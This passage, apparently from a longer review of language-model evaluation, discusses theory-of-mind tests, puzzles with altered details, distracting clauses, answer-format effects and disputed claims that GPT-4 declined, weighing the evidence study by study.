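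GPT-4's answer isn't obviously wrong, because the story never says what Lisa knew. In the *Peer Review Information* that Nature Human Behaviour published with the paper, one referee agreed with GPT-4 about a similar story, in which Uncle Tom makes a remark about apple pie. The referee thought Tom might have known what kind of pie it was and assumed that his hosts knew he disliked it. People gave the expected answer to that story only 78% of the time, so
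Strachan and colleagues tell the curtain story in their paper instead, where 92% did. Since most people infer the intended answer, the curtain story isn't really an underspecified task. But the question can mean "What does the story establish?" or "What probably happened?", and GPT-4 seems to have answered the first.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might identify both possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the more likely one but not commit to it. To distinguish between them, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it still missed about 9% of the faux pas.

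"Didn't know" was the right answer to every question, so a model that always attributes ignorance would get a perfect score on both wordings. The researchers therefore wrote three versions of each of six new stories. In one the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, in another that the speaker did, and in the third neither. GPT-4's answers shifted toward whichever the remark suggested, as people's did. It also gave uncertain answers most often when the remark was neutral, as it should have. It did so 42 times out of 90, compared with 6 when the remark suggested ignorance and 17 when it suggested knowledge.

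Llama 2 gave much the same answers whether the remark was neutral or suggested that the speaker knew. It also answered that somebody had made an offensive remark in every story, including the harmless ones. Its perfect score probably came from a tendency to attribute ignorance, which suited the original test. The original faux pas scores alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

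GPT-4's low score on the original question is poor evidence of a missing skill, because the phrase "more likely" doesn't reveal which answer is right and the three-version control rules out the simplest trick. The reason for GPT-4's reluctance is less certain. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training against making things up taught it to avoid claims the text didn't fully support. Another referee objected that such caution should also have lowered GPT-4's score on the hinting test, since understanding hints also requires inferring what isn't stated. Strachan and colleagues replied that a question about a hint invites speculation, while the faux pas question requires a commitment. That could be right, but they couldn't test it because they had no access to the training.

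### People fail some of the alterations too

Ullman had called the alterations trivial, meaning that they shouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. The 2023 paper didn't test this on people, but Strachan and colleagues did, after a referee asked them to take the alterations seriously. They wrote 15 items based on the four transfer alterations, using three different stories, and gave one item to each of 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as before, but the people also failed on half of the alterations.

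According to the authors' replies in *Peer Review Information*, people did poorly when the character could discover the truth only after coming back into the room, as with the transparent containers and the cat sitting on top of them. They did better when the character's knowledge was settled beforehand, as when Mark phones John or when the question is about Mark himself. People may have done poorly in the first kind of case because they took the question to be about the moment John walks in, before he has looked around. On that reading, "the basket" is a sensible answer and the answer key is wrong.

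This weakens half of the case against the models, but human error doesn't excuse their failures on the phone call and the question about Mark. A referee also made the reasonable complaint that Strachan and colleagues passed too quickly over how much worse the models did than people on the alterations. If people and models both fail an item, the item may be bad, but the size of the difference between them still needs explaining.

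The volunteers saw only items from the transfer story, not the ones about the transparent bag of popcorn. Later papers sometimes cite the human results as if they covered both.

### Adding one sentence at a time

Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time on a task about transparent containers with false labels, where guessing between the contents and the label would give 50%. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tried to find the step where the models went wrong. Their method, SCALPEL, uses minimal pairs. They take a story that the model fails, spell out one thing that a human reader would take for granted, and see whether the score changes.

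In one of the 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam" in the freezer. She reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model has to choose between "ice cream" and "jam" to complete "She loves eating". Each model answered every version of every story 20 times.

| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a "transparent" container | 22% | 20% |
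| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Adds that anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Control: she reads the label, looks, and recognizes what it says | not tested | 27% |
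| Control: she reads the label, looks, and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Kosinski suggested that GPT-3.5 didn't understand the word "transparent", and the second and third rows test this explanation for both models. Explaining the word made no difference to either model. Pi and colleagues say this doesn't prove that the models understood it, but poor vocabulary is clearly not the main problem.

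Adding that Anna looks at the container doubled GPT-4's score to 40%, which is still worse than guessing. GPT-4 had apparently not inferred that she saw through the transparent container when she read its label. The score was nearly as high when the looking came before the reading, so the improvement did not depend much on mentioning the container closer to the question than the label. GPT-4 reached 90% only when the prompt stated that Anna recognized what was inside, and GPT-3.5 barely passed 50% even then.

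The two controls test other explanations for that jump. One is that any extra sentence would have helped by moving the last mention of the label further from the question. In that case, "recognizes what it says" should have worked about as well, but it brought GPT-4 only to 27%. The other is that GPT-4 needed a reminder that Anna has a mind. "Visualizes what is inside" gives that reminder without saying that she knows the contents, and it brought GPT-4 to 56%. Pi and colleagues added these controls after seeing the first results, and by then OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they had used.

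One possible reading of the table is that GPT-4 could reason about beliefs but failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container can tell what it holds. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) take this view in their review of the field, *Understanding Large Language Models*, and attribute many of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world. Such gaps are unsurprising in systems that learned from text without seeing objects like transparent bags. If they are right, the altered task tested something other than theory of mind.

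The less generous reading is that the last sentence gives the answer away. The story is meant to test whether the solver can work out what Anna knows, but the phrase "recognizes what is inside" states it. The solver only has to connect her knowledge with her delight. Pi and colleagues partly accept this, writing that a reasoner with a robust theory of mind should make such inferences without help, and that the inferences are arguably a crucial part of the ability. One of the journal's referees had made a similar point against Strachan and colleagues. The ordinary Sally story also depends on knowing that people can't see into a room they have left, and nobody excuses a failure on that story as a gap in knowledge of physics.

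The second control is also hard to explain on the generous reading. Visualizing the contents of a container doesn't tell you what they are. If anything, someone who has just read "jam" might visualize jam. Yet the control sentence produced about half of the improvement from 20% to 90%. Just mentioning "what is inside" may have pushed GPT-4 toward naming the contents, and the table can't rule this out because the contents were the right answer in every row. Another control could test this by putting the ice cream in an opaque container, saying that Anna wonders what is inside, and checking whether GPT-4 still answers "jam".

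The rows in which Anna looks at the container are probably the most informative, because they add an event without stating what she learned from it. They show that one missing step accounts for some of GPT-4's failures. The 90% row narrows down where the rest of the trouble was, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had the whole skill all along. (A later section discusses whether a sentence like that should count as help.)

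### The same answers or the same reasoning?

By 2025 researchers had good evidence both for and against theory of mind in language models. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, suggest that part of the disagreement is about what it means to have a theory of mind. When people infer a belief from someone's action, they take the action as input and produce a mental state as output. A model might give the same outputs as people, which they call matching behavior, or use the same kind of process to produce them, which they call matching computation. For example, a table of memorized products and a person doing long multiplication can give identical answers to every question on a test, even though they use different processes.

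This distinction explains why both sides could be right. Researchers who credited models with theory of mind mostly showed that the models gave the same answers as humans on standard tasks. Their critics used altered tasks to argue that the models reached those answers in a different way than humans do. Hu and colleagues think how models reach their answers matters more than whether the answers match, and they want tests based on a theory of how the reasoning works.

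They also think altered tasks have a problem of their own, even though Ullman wrote the best-known ones. Each alteration adds task demands by making the story longer or stranger, so a solver may fail because it can't keep track of more characters or work out some physical detail. The wording can also mislead. In one of Shapira and colleagues' items, the label on a hard drive "confusingly" says that it contains video files when it contains audio. A new engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, and the expected answer is that she believes the boss. But a reader who has just read "confusingly" has good reason to expect that somebody in the story will get confused.

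Even a true and harmless detail can mislead readers. If a story says that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, readers wonder why the writer mentioned it and may conclude that she has to rely on the label. A child watching the scene acted out with puppets would never get that hint. Linda's description may have misled people in the same way. Hu and colleagues suspect that people who know they are taking a test may be better than models at ignoring such cues, partly because companies train models to be cooperative.

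They also worry about a form of contamination they call "training away" an evaluation, in which a company trains a model, deliberately or not, on altered stories it used to fail. To avoid this, they recommend testing open models that don't change after release. They recommend testing every new item on people too, since intuitions about what people find easy had proved unreliable.

### Later tests

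In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's paper, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose using transparent containers to detect whether a model was trained specifically on theory-of-mind tasks, as they think newer models may have been. They expect such a model to attribute false beliefs too readily, so they would take it as a sign of the training if a model attributed one to someone looking at a transparent container. The letter reports no new data. The SCALPEL results are a problem for the proposal, because a model could make the same mistake by failing to infer that someone who looks at the container recognizes what is inside. The human results suggest that some people would make the mistake too, at least in the transfer story.

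Other researchers have stopped using tests that ask a question about a story. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024), which argues that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken, distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, adapting to them sensibly. Many open models did well at the first but struggled with the second, even when their partner followed a very simple rule. This criticism differs from Ullman's because it would apply even to a model that answered every reworded story correctly, since the model could still make no use of its predictions about other people when it has to act.

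Published conclusions still differ. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, used questions about beliefs about beliefs, such as what I think you believe she knows. GPT-4 did about as well as adults overall, and better than them on questions with six layers. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether a slightly later model had a coherent understanding of how mental states cause behavior, and concluded that it did not. This is the disagreement Hu and colleagues described, since Street and colleagues compare answers while Muchovej and colleagues look for the reasoning behind them. Both papers tested models that are now old.

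*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tests a newer model with a game instead of a story. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same list of four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. In an invented example, one is a nurse, the other is a pilot, and the words are "stethoscope", "cockpit", "emergency" and "house". If both know both professions, they should choose "emergency", which relates to both jobs. If only the nurse knows the other's profession, both should choose "cockpit", because the pilot has no reason to think of nursing and the nurse knows this. If neither knows the other's profession, the expected choice is "house", the common word unrelated to either job.

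Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 14 models tested, made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the others made it in only 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew.

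Old Sally stories in the training data wouldn't help much with this game, so Gemini's results are better evidence of usable theory of mind than another set of false-belief scores would be. But each combination of situation and prompt has only ten games, so a single game moves a score by ten points. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have given it an advantage, because its own sense of which words go with which jobs determined the right answers. And "house" is the right choice only if it stands out to both players as the neutral word, so it is worth checking whether it would stand out to people before counting other choices as failures of theory of mind.

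## Classic puzzles with one detail changed

Altered false-belief stories are one example of a more general method. A researcher takes a puzzle that probably appears many times in models' training data, changes a detail so that the famous answer is wrong, and checks whether a model gives that answer anyway. The change often makes the puzzle trivial, in which case difficulty can't explain a failure.

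In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) altered 97 well-known puzzles in this way. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Can they all end up the same color?

The chameleons can't all become the same color. Each meeting takes one chameleon away from two of the colors and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colors either stays the same or changes by three. For every chameleon to be maroon, purple and yellow must both reach zero, so their difference must have started as a multiple of three. The same reasoning applies to the other colors, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of three.

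Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, correctly answered that this was possible, but for a bad reason. It found that the argument from the original puzzle no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that the chameleons could get there without explaining how.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) includes a riddle that needs no mathematics. A cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day. A model that says the horse is called Monday is wrongly applying the solution to the original riddle.

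Both examples change a premise. Researchers also add a clause that makes no difference to the answer, or write a question whose most important premise the reader has to infer. In every case the new answer has to be beyond dispute, which is hard to achieve. *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, 2024) contains an early set of 30 questions, 12 of them logic puzzles. Santilli, in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong by Sean Williams and James Huckle*, objects that many of the questions, including one about the best way to find the fastest of six horses, have several good answers.

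### Four explanations for the old answer

A model that gives the famous answer may have misread the altered puzzle as the original. It may have noticed the change but treated it as a typo, or read the change correctly but then reverted to the familiar solution. It may also be unable to do the reasoning. These explanations predict different results when a tester intervenes.

| Explanation | The model restates the puzzle | The tester says the wording is deliberate | The tester puts the same logic in a new story |
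|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the original into the text | Gives the original | May help, if the model reads again | Helps |
| Takes the change for a typing error | Gives the change, or "corrects" it | Helps | Helps |
| Slips back into the familiar solution | Gives the change | Helps little | Helps |
| Can't do the reasoning | Gives the change | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

The first two explanations are misreadings, because the model answers a different question from the one in the text. In the third, the model understands the task and has the skill, but doesn't use it. Different explanations could hold for different puzzles, even with the same model.

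### The same puzzle in a new story

Malek and colleagues retold 64 of their trivial puzzles. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third team. The logic is the same, but the text no longer resembles a famous puzzle. The table gives the percentage of the 64 that some of the models solved. All of these models are now old.

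| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this test did better with the new story, so resemblance to the original had been lowering their scores. But GPT-4o still failed almost half of the retold puzzles, which were supposed to be obvious. Resemblance can't explain those failures, and some of them probably reflect weak reasoning. o3, the strongest model on the trivial puzzles, solved about three more with the new story. The new stories may also have been clearer, since Malek and colleagues had o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write them and then checked the results.

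Four people also read the models' solutions to all 97 trivial puzzles, looking for steps or assumptions that belonged to the original puzzle. They found some in 76 of GPT-4o's solutions and 38 of o1's. In 31 of those GPT-4o solutions and 22 of those o1 solutions, the model gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle and got the answer wrong.

Fascendini and colleagues linked the errors to memory more directly. They gave nine models the first 40% of each of 30 riddles and asked them to recite the rest word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. On average the models solved 85% of the originals and 51% of the altered riddles. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

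These were recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but they answered without extended reasoning, in which a model works through the problem at length in writing before it replies. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 91% right across both kinds of riddle.

Some of the altered riddles are also flawed. One asks "How is this possible?" about a man who stays one night and leaves the next day, an odd question that invites the reader to look for a catch. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only literal answers, but found that inventive ones sometimes worked too, so their main results count those as correct.

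### Noticing a change and overriding it

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that reasoning models often identify an altered detail but then disregard it. One of their puzzles changes the Fibonacci problem, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month, by making the pair permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model rejected this answer as too trivial, assumed the rabbits were *temporarily* infertile, and calculated the usual Fibonacci numbers. Another puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which the model treated as a typo.

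To measure how often this happens, Jang and colleagues scored understanding of the conditions separately from the final answer. Another model compared the first 15 paragraphs of each response with the correct solution, and counted the conditions as understood if any step was similar. The best comparison is between two modes of Qwen3-32B on 80 altered puzzles. With extended reasoning off, it seemed to understand the conditions in 84% of attempts and solved 68%. With reasoning on, those figures were 96% and 37%.

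That is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the model never detected the change. It doesn't show why the model didn't act on it, and the check is lenient, since a response could pass because of one familiar-looking step. The effect varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73% to 53% with reasoning on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 66%.

If the models failed because they suspected typing errors, telling them there were none should have fixed the problem. Jang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B on altered competition math problems, using three versions of a hint that the text was correct and that the model should follow it. On problems adapted from the AIME, an American high-school competition, the model's score rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the hint. On a second set, it rose from 31% to between 32% and 41%. The model solved 73% and 86% of the original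 problems in the two sets, respectively. Suspected typing errors may therefore explain some of the failures, but apparently not most of them.

The math scores are less reliable than the puzzle scores because some of the answer keys are wrong. In one problem, the numbers 1 to 9 are assigned to nine letters, with the first six letters taking consecutive numbers, and the task is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The key gives 1/36, but (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) is 6/504, or 1/84, which is smaller. Another key gives x = −1 as the solution to an equation, but that value makes a denominator zero. In a third problem, the task is to find the least value of a sum that has none, since one of its terms can come as close to 1 as you like without reaching it.

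These are three of the six math problems that Jang and colleagues print as samples, and all of them were supposed to have passed checks by a model and a person. A model that reasons well enough to find 1/84 gets no credit, so the faulty keys may have made extended reasoning look worse than it is. They also limit how far any hint could have raised the scores. The puzzles are less likely to have faulty keys because their answers are so simple (in one, the solver has to say which of 12 identical coins is heavier), but all 80 are versions of ten puzzles.

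Reading a model's reasoning can show where an answer went wrong. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) does this for models that receive conflicting instructions. It distinguishes three kinds of failure. In the first, the reasoning omits or misstates an instruction. In the second, it states the instructions correctly but selects the wrong one to follow. In the third, it selects the right one, but the final answer doesn't follow it. The infertile rabbits would belong in the second group, since the reasoning mentioned the condition but treated it as irrelevant. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found performance losses that often exceeded 60% on altered elementary-school problems in Chinese, but a wrong answer alone doesn't show which kind of failure caused it.

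### Small kiwis and Alice's sisters

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took problems from GSM8K, the grade-school math benchmark, and added irrelevant clauses that left the answers unchanged. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on the altered problems fell for every model tested, in the worst case by more than 65%.

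These models are old, but the question about reading remains. School problems rarely mention a number for no reason, and the word "but" suggests that the small kiwis matter. Children make this kind of mistake too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. About three quarters of the pupils calculated an age from the two numbers.

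For several models, the errors came from more than a habit of using every number, which examples should have corrected. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems before the question, each with its own irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples, and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, did slightly worse. Eight solved versions of the *same* problem without the clause didn't help most of the models shown either, although they helped some weaker ones a great deal.

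*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) used a short question with no famous original and no irrelevant clause: "Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4o, the best model in the main test, was right 65% of the time, and several other models were never right.

To find out whether the models had trouble with the words or the arithmetic, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence and changed the question. Models that had scored zero could say how many siblings Alice has, how many girls there are in total, and how many brothers Alice's sister has. This rules out a problem with adding or with the word "sister", but not misreading. A model that ignores "Alice's brother" and counts Alice's sisters will wrongly answer six. If it makes the same mistake with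 "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?", it counts Alice's brothers and gets the right answer, so this control question can't detect the most obvious misreading of the original.

Constant misreading wouldn't fully explain these results, however, because GPT-4's success rate ranged from nearly zero to nearly 100% depending on which small numbers the question used. A model that always misread the question would have failed with all of them, and one that lacked the skill shouldn't have succeeded so reliably with any.

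### Should I walk or drive?

In early 2026 people began asking models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 or 100 meters away. Many models recommended walking because the distance is so short, without accounting for the need to bring the car. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive" over "walk", a better result than 48 of the 53 models achieved. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models chose walking and 12 chose driving.

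This question contains no false statements or apparent typos. It doesn't say where the car is, but most people infer that it is at home, so the task isn't underspecified. A model might still fail because it assumed the car was already at the car wash. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested the question on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 attempts per version of the prompt. The model never answered the plain question correctly. Adding facts about the car, including where it was parked, raised the success rate to 30%. The success rate was 85% when the prompt included no facts about the car but made the model set out the situation and its task before answering.

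Restating the task was enough to prevent most of the failures on this question, so they didn't come from missing information. This suggests that the model could read the task and work out the answer, but normally didn't use what it had read when answering. The remedy is fragile, though. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instruction worked 100 times out of 100 on the next version of the model, Sonnet 4.6, but only between 0% and 30% of the time when it was part of a long set of other instructions.

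*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models preferred walking or driving. Six preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model toward driving, whereas changing the goal had small and inconsistent effects. The car wash still had some influence. At any given distance, the models leaned more toward driving to the car wash than to a coffee shop, but not enough to outweigh the short walk.

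*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,145 questions built on the same principle, such as detailed plans for carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model has to point out that the plan can't work and decline to carry it out. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55%, GPT-5.5 passed 46%, and eight of the 12 models passed fewer than 30%. To make the questions hard, Wu and colleagues kept those that a strong model had failed and rewrote those that it had passed, so the scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

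Some answers mentioned the problem and went ahead with the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues asked four models that had done this about the missing fact without the plan. More than 90% of the answers were correct, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had the knowledge but suppressed it. But these models had already mentioned the problem, so the correct answers aren't surprising, and they are only weak evidence about the answers that never mentioned it. Wu and colleagues found better evidence when they added a general instruction to check first whether a plan is feasible. It substantially raised the scores of both models they tried it on.

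Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and companies have released stronger models since, so none of these rates describes the best models at the end of the year. Newer models tend to make fewer errors on puzzles with changed premises. GPT-4o solved 20% of Malek and colleagues' 97 trivial puzzles, and o3, released about a year later, solved 74%. But people keep finding new questions of this kind that models get wrong even when they can solve the old ones.

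### Altered questions put to people

Fascendini and colleagues also gave their riddles to 100 adults, who showed the opposite pattern, solving about half of the original riddles and 80% of the altered ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, and it makes people look much better than models at reading the question, because the analysis left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models could recite many of them. Someone who has never heard the riddle about the horse called Sunday can't give its old answer from memory.

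The Moses illusion is a closer match, because it affects people who know the original. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. About four in five answered "two", although they knew that Noah built the ark and had been warned that some questions might contain a mistake. In later experiments, people made the error less often when the wrong name was Adam, who has less in common with Noah than Moses does.

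Most people who answer "two" seem not to notice the change, and warning them doesn't prevent the mistake. A reader who doesn't notice the change can't apply a hint to it, so the failure of Jang and colleagues' hints doesn't prove that Qwen had read the altered problems correctly.

People can also get stuck on a method. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) compares some errors in models to the Einstellung effect, in which earlier experience hinders people on a new problem. In Abraham Luchins's 1942 experiments, people solved a series of problems about measuring water by filling the largest of three jars and pouring off the excess in several steps. Many then failed a problem that needed only one subtraction, because they kept trying the long method, which didn't work on it. People who hadn't practiced the long method found that problem easy. One of Jang and colleagues'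 puzzles is almost the same. The solver has to measure three gallons with several jugs, one of which holds exactly three gallons.

In the best-known problem from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. The correct answer is 5 cents. In 2013 Wim De Neys and colleagues compared this kind of problem with a version without the trick, which gives the price of the more expensive item directly as a round sum. About a fifth of people solved the tricky version, and nearly everyone solved the plain one. People who get the tricky version wrong may have read "$1 more than the ball" as "$1", and so answered a familiar question instead of the one on the page.

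### Is this kind of misreading a reasoning fault?

One defense of the models is that answering the original riddle is a sensible guess. Nearly every text that looks like a riddle has a trick in it, and someone who types a famous riddle with a detail wrong has usually misremembered it. Suppose 90 out of 100 such users want the original. A model that answers the original will help those 90 and fail the ten who meant what they wrote, including anyone testing the model.

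Fascendini and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter whether we call this pattern matching or rational inference, because either way the model hasn't checked what the problem requires. That seems hasty, since a careful reader could check and still decide that the user had made a slip, though a careful reader would say so. A model can answer the question as written and add that the famous version has a different answer, which serves all 100 users. A model that answers a different question without saying so has made a mistake even if its guess about the user is right, because the user can't tell which question it answered.

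Whether the mistake also counts against the model's *reasoning* depends on what the score is for, as Messick suggested for such cases. If a model solves the puzzle about football fans and fails the one about chameleons, it has the method, and the second result doesn't prove that it can't reason. But for someone who wants the model to check leases, the second result is more useful, because most leases follow a standard form and the clause that matters is often the one that somebody changed.

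## Scores that depend on how the answer must be given

A model's score can depend heavily on the form its answer must take, even when the question stays the same. A tester may ask the model to write out a solution, pick a letter, or fill in a JSON object.

### Four skills, each tested in two ways

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes the idea of task demands from research on children and applies it to answer formats. Among other things, it compares production with forced choice. In production, the model writes an answer freely. In forced choice, the model writes nothing, and the tester checks what probability it assigns to each of several given answers. The model succeeds if the right answer is the most probable of these. Production is more demanding because a model can give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives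 and still write something else. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 20%, the tempting wrong answer 10%, and spreads the other 70% over hundreds of other continuations. It passes the forced choice but usually writes something wrong.

The other comparison is between asking a model for a judgment and reading off its probabilities. To test whether a model has learned some grammar, a tester can ask it which of two sentences is more correct, or check which one it assigns a higher probability. Asking requires the model to interpret the question, whereas checking probabilities relies on predicting text, which is what the model was trained to do.

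| Skill | Example | More demanding method | Less demanding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by analogy | Continue a pattern in a grid of digits | Write the missing digits | Choose from a set of answers |
| Resisting a tempting answer | A chair and a coat cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. What does the coat cost? | Write the price | Choose between $1.50 and the tempting $3 |
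| Predicting a word | The last word of a short passage | Ask which word comes next | Read off the word's probability |
| Grammar | "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "that chairs" | Ask which sentence is more correct | Compare the two probabilities |

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The less demanding method generally gave better results, and this difference, which they call the demand gap, tended to be larger in smaller models. The trend was statistically significant for every skill except resisting a tempting answer. They also tested copies of one model saved at ten points in its training, and its skill at analogies and word prediction was detectable earlier with the less demanding methods.

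A demanding answer format can therefore make the gap between a weak model and a strong one look larger than it is. Bean and colleagues had suspected that complex instructions can do the same.

Guessing probably explains part of the gap on the price questions. A model that can't work out the coat's price will pick the right one of two options about half the time, but will almost never write the right price unprompted by options. The small models slightly preferred the right price to the tempting one, but strongly preferred odd answers that weren't among the options. The grammar result is better evidence, because a model that guesses gets half the items right by either method.

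All 13 were also base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Asking them a question puts them at a particular disadvantage, so the gap may well be smaller in the chat models most people use.

### Is this sentence grammatical?

Linguists had already argued about the difference between asking a model and measuring it. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical. The models were often wrong, changed their answers when asked again, and tended to say yes. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models failed to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

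The same year, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy reported that asking models about language generally gave worse results than measuring probabilities directly. They found this with three wordings of the question, in English and Chinese. In 2024 Hu, Levy and three others arranged Dentella's material into minimal pairs and compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences in each. The models were highly accurate by this method, and their preferences closely followed human judgments.

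The same model can score poorly when asked whether sentences are grammatical and well when a tester compares the probabilities it assigns to them. Suppose a model answers yes to every question. If half the sentences are grammatical, it will score 50%. But it may still assign a higher probability to each grammatical sentence than to its ungrammatical partner. It would then score 100% on the probability comparison, which its habit of saying yes doesn't affect.

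Dentella's group replied that Hu and colleagues had applied different standards to people and models, since the people had answered the yes-or-no question. That is a fair objection to calling the models humanlike, because ranking two sentences is easier than deciding whether one of them, seen alone, is acceptable. But the reply doesn't undermine the evidence that the models were sensitive to grammar, which the original study had denied. Both results matter to someone who wants a model to proofread a letter, because a proofreader has to say when a sentence is wrong.

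### Did GPT-4 get worse?

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4 had gotten worse between March and June. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but 2.4% in June. The share of its programs that ran when copied straight from the answer also fell, from 52% to 10%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, objected to both results. The June model had started to wrap its code in the marks that chat windows use to display code. Those marks aren't part of the program, so the output didn't run. Chen and colleagues hadn't checked whether the code inside was correct. When they removed the marks for a revised version of their paper, the June model solved about 70% of the coding problems, up from about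 50% for the earlier version.

The math test had a different fault. Every number in it was prime, so the right answer was always yes. A model that switched from always answering yes to always answering no would fall from 100% to 0% without any change in its ability to test for primes. The reported figures are close to what such a switch would produce.

In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 numbers that weren't prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the June model did no better than that. The March model did much better, so a change in the model's usual answer can't fully explain the fall. Chen and colleagues attributed part of it to the June model no longer working step by step when prompted to. That change causes problems for anyone who relied on the old prompt, but it isn't evidence that the model lost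 the skill, because slightly different prompts might be needed to bring the skill out, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

### The Tower of Hanoi and the list of moves

A larger dispute began with puzzles that have very long answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In another puzzle, red and blue checkers trade places along a line. In a third, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

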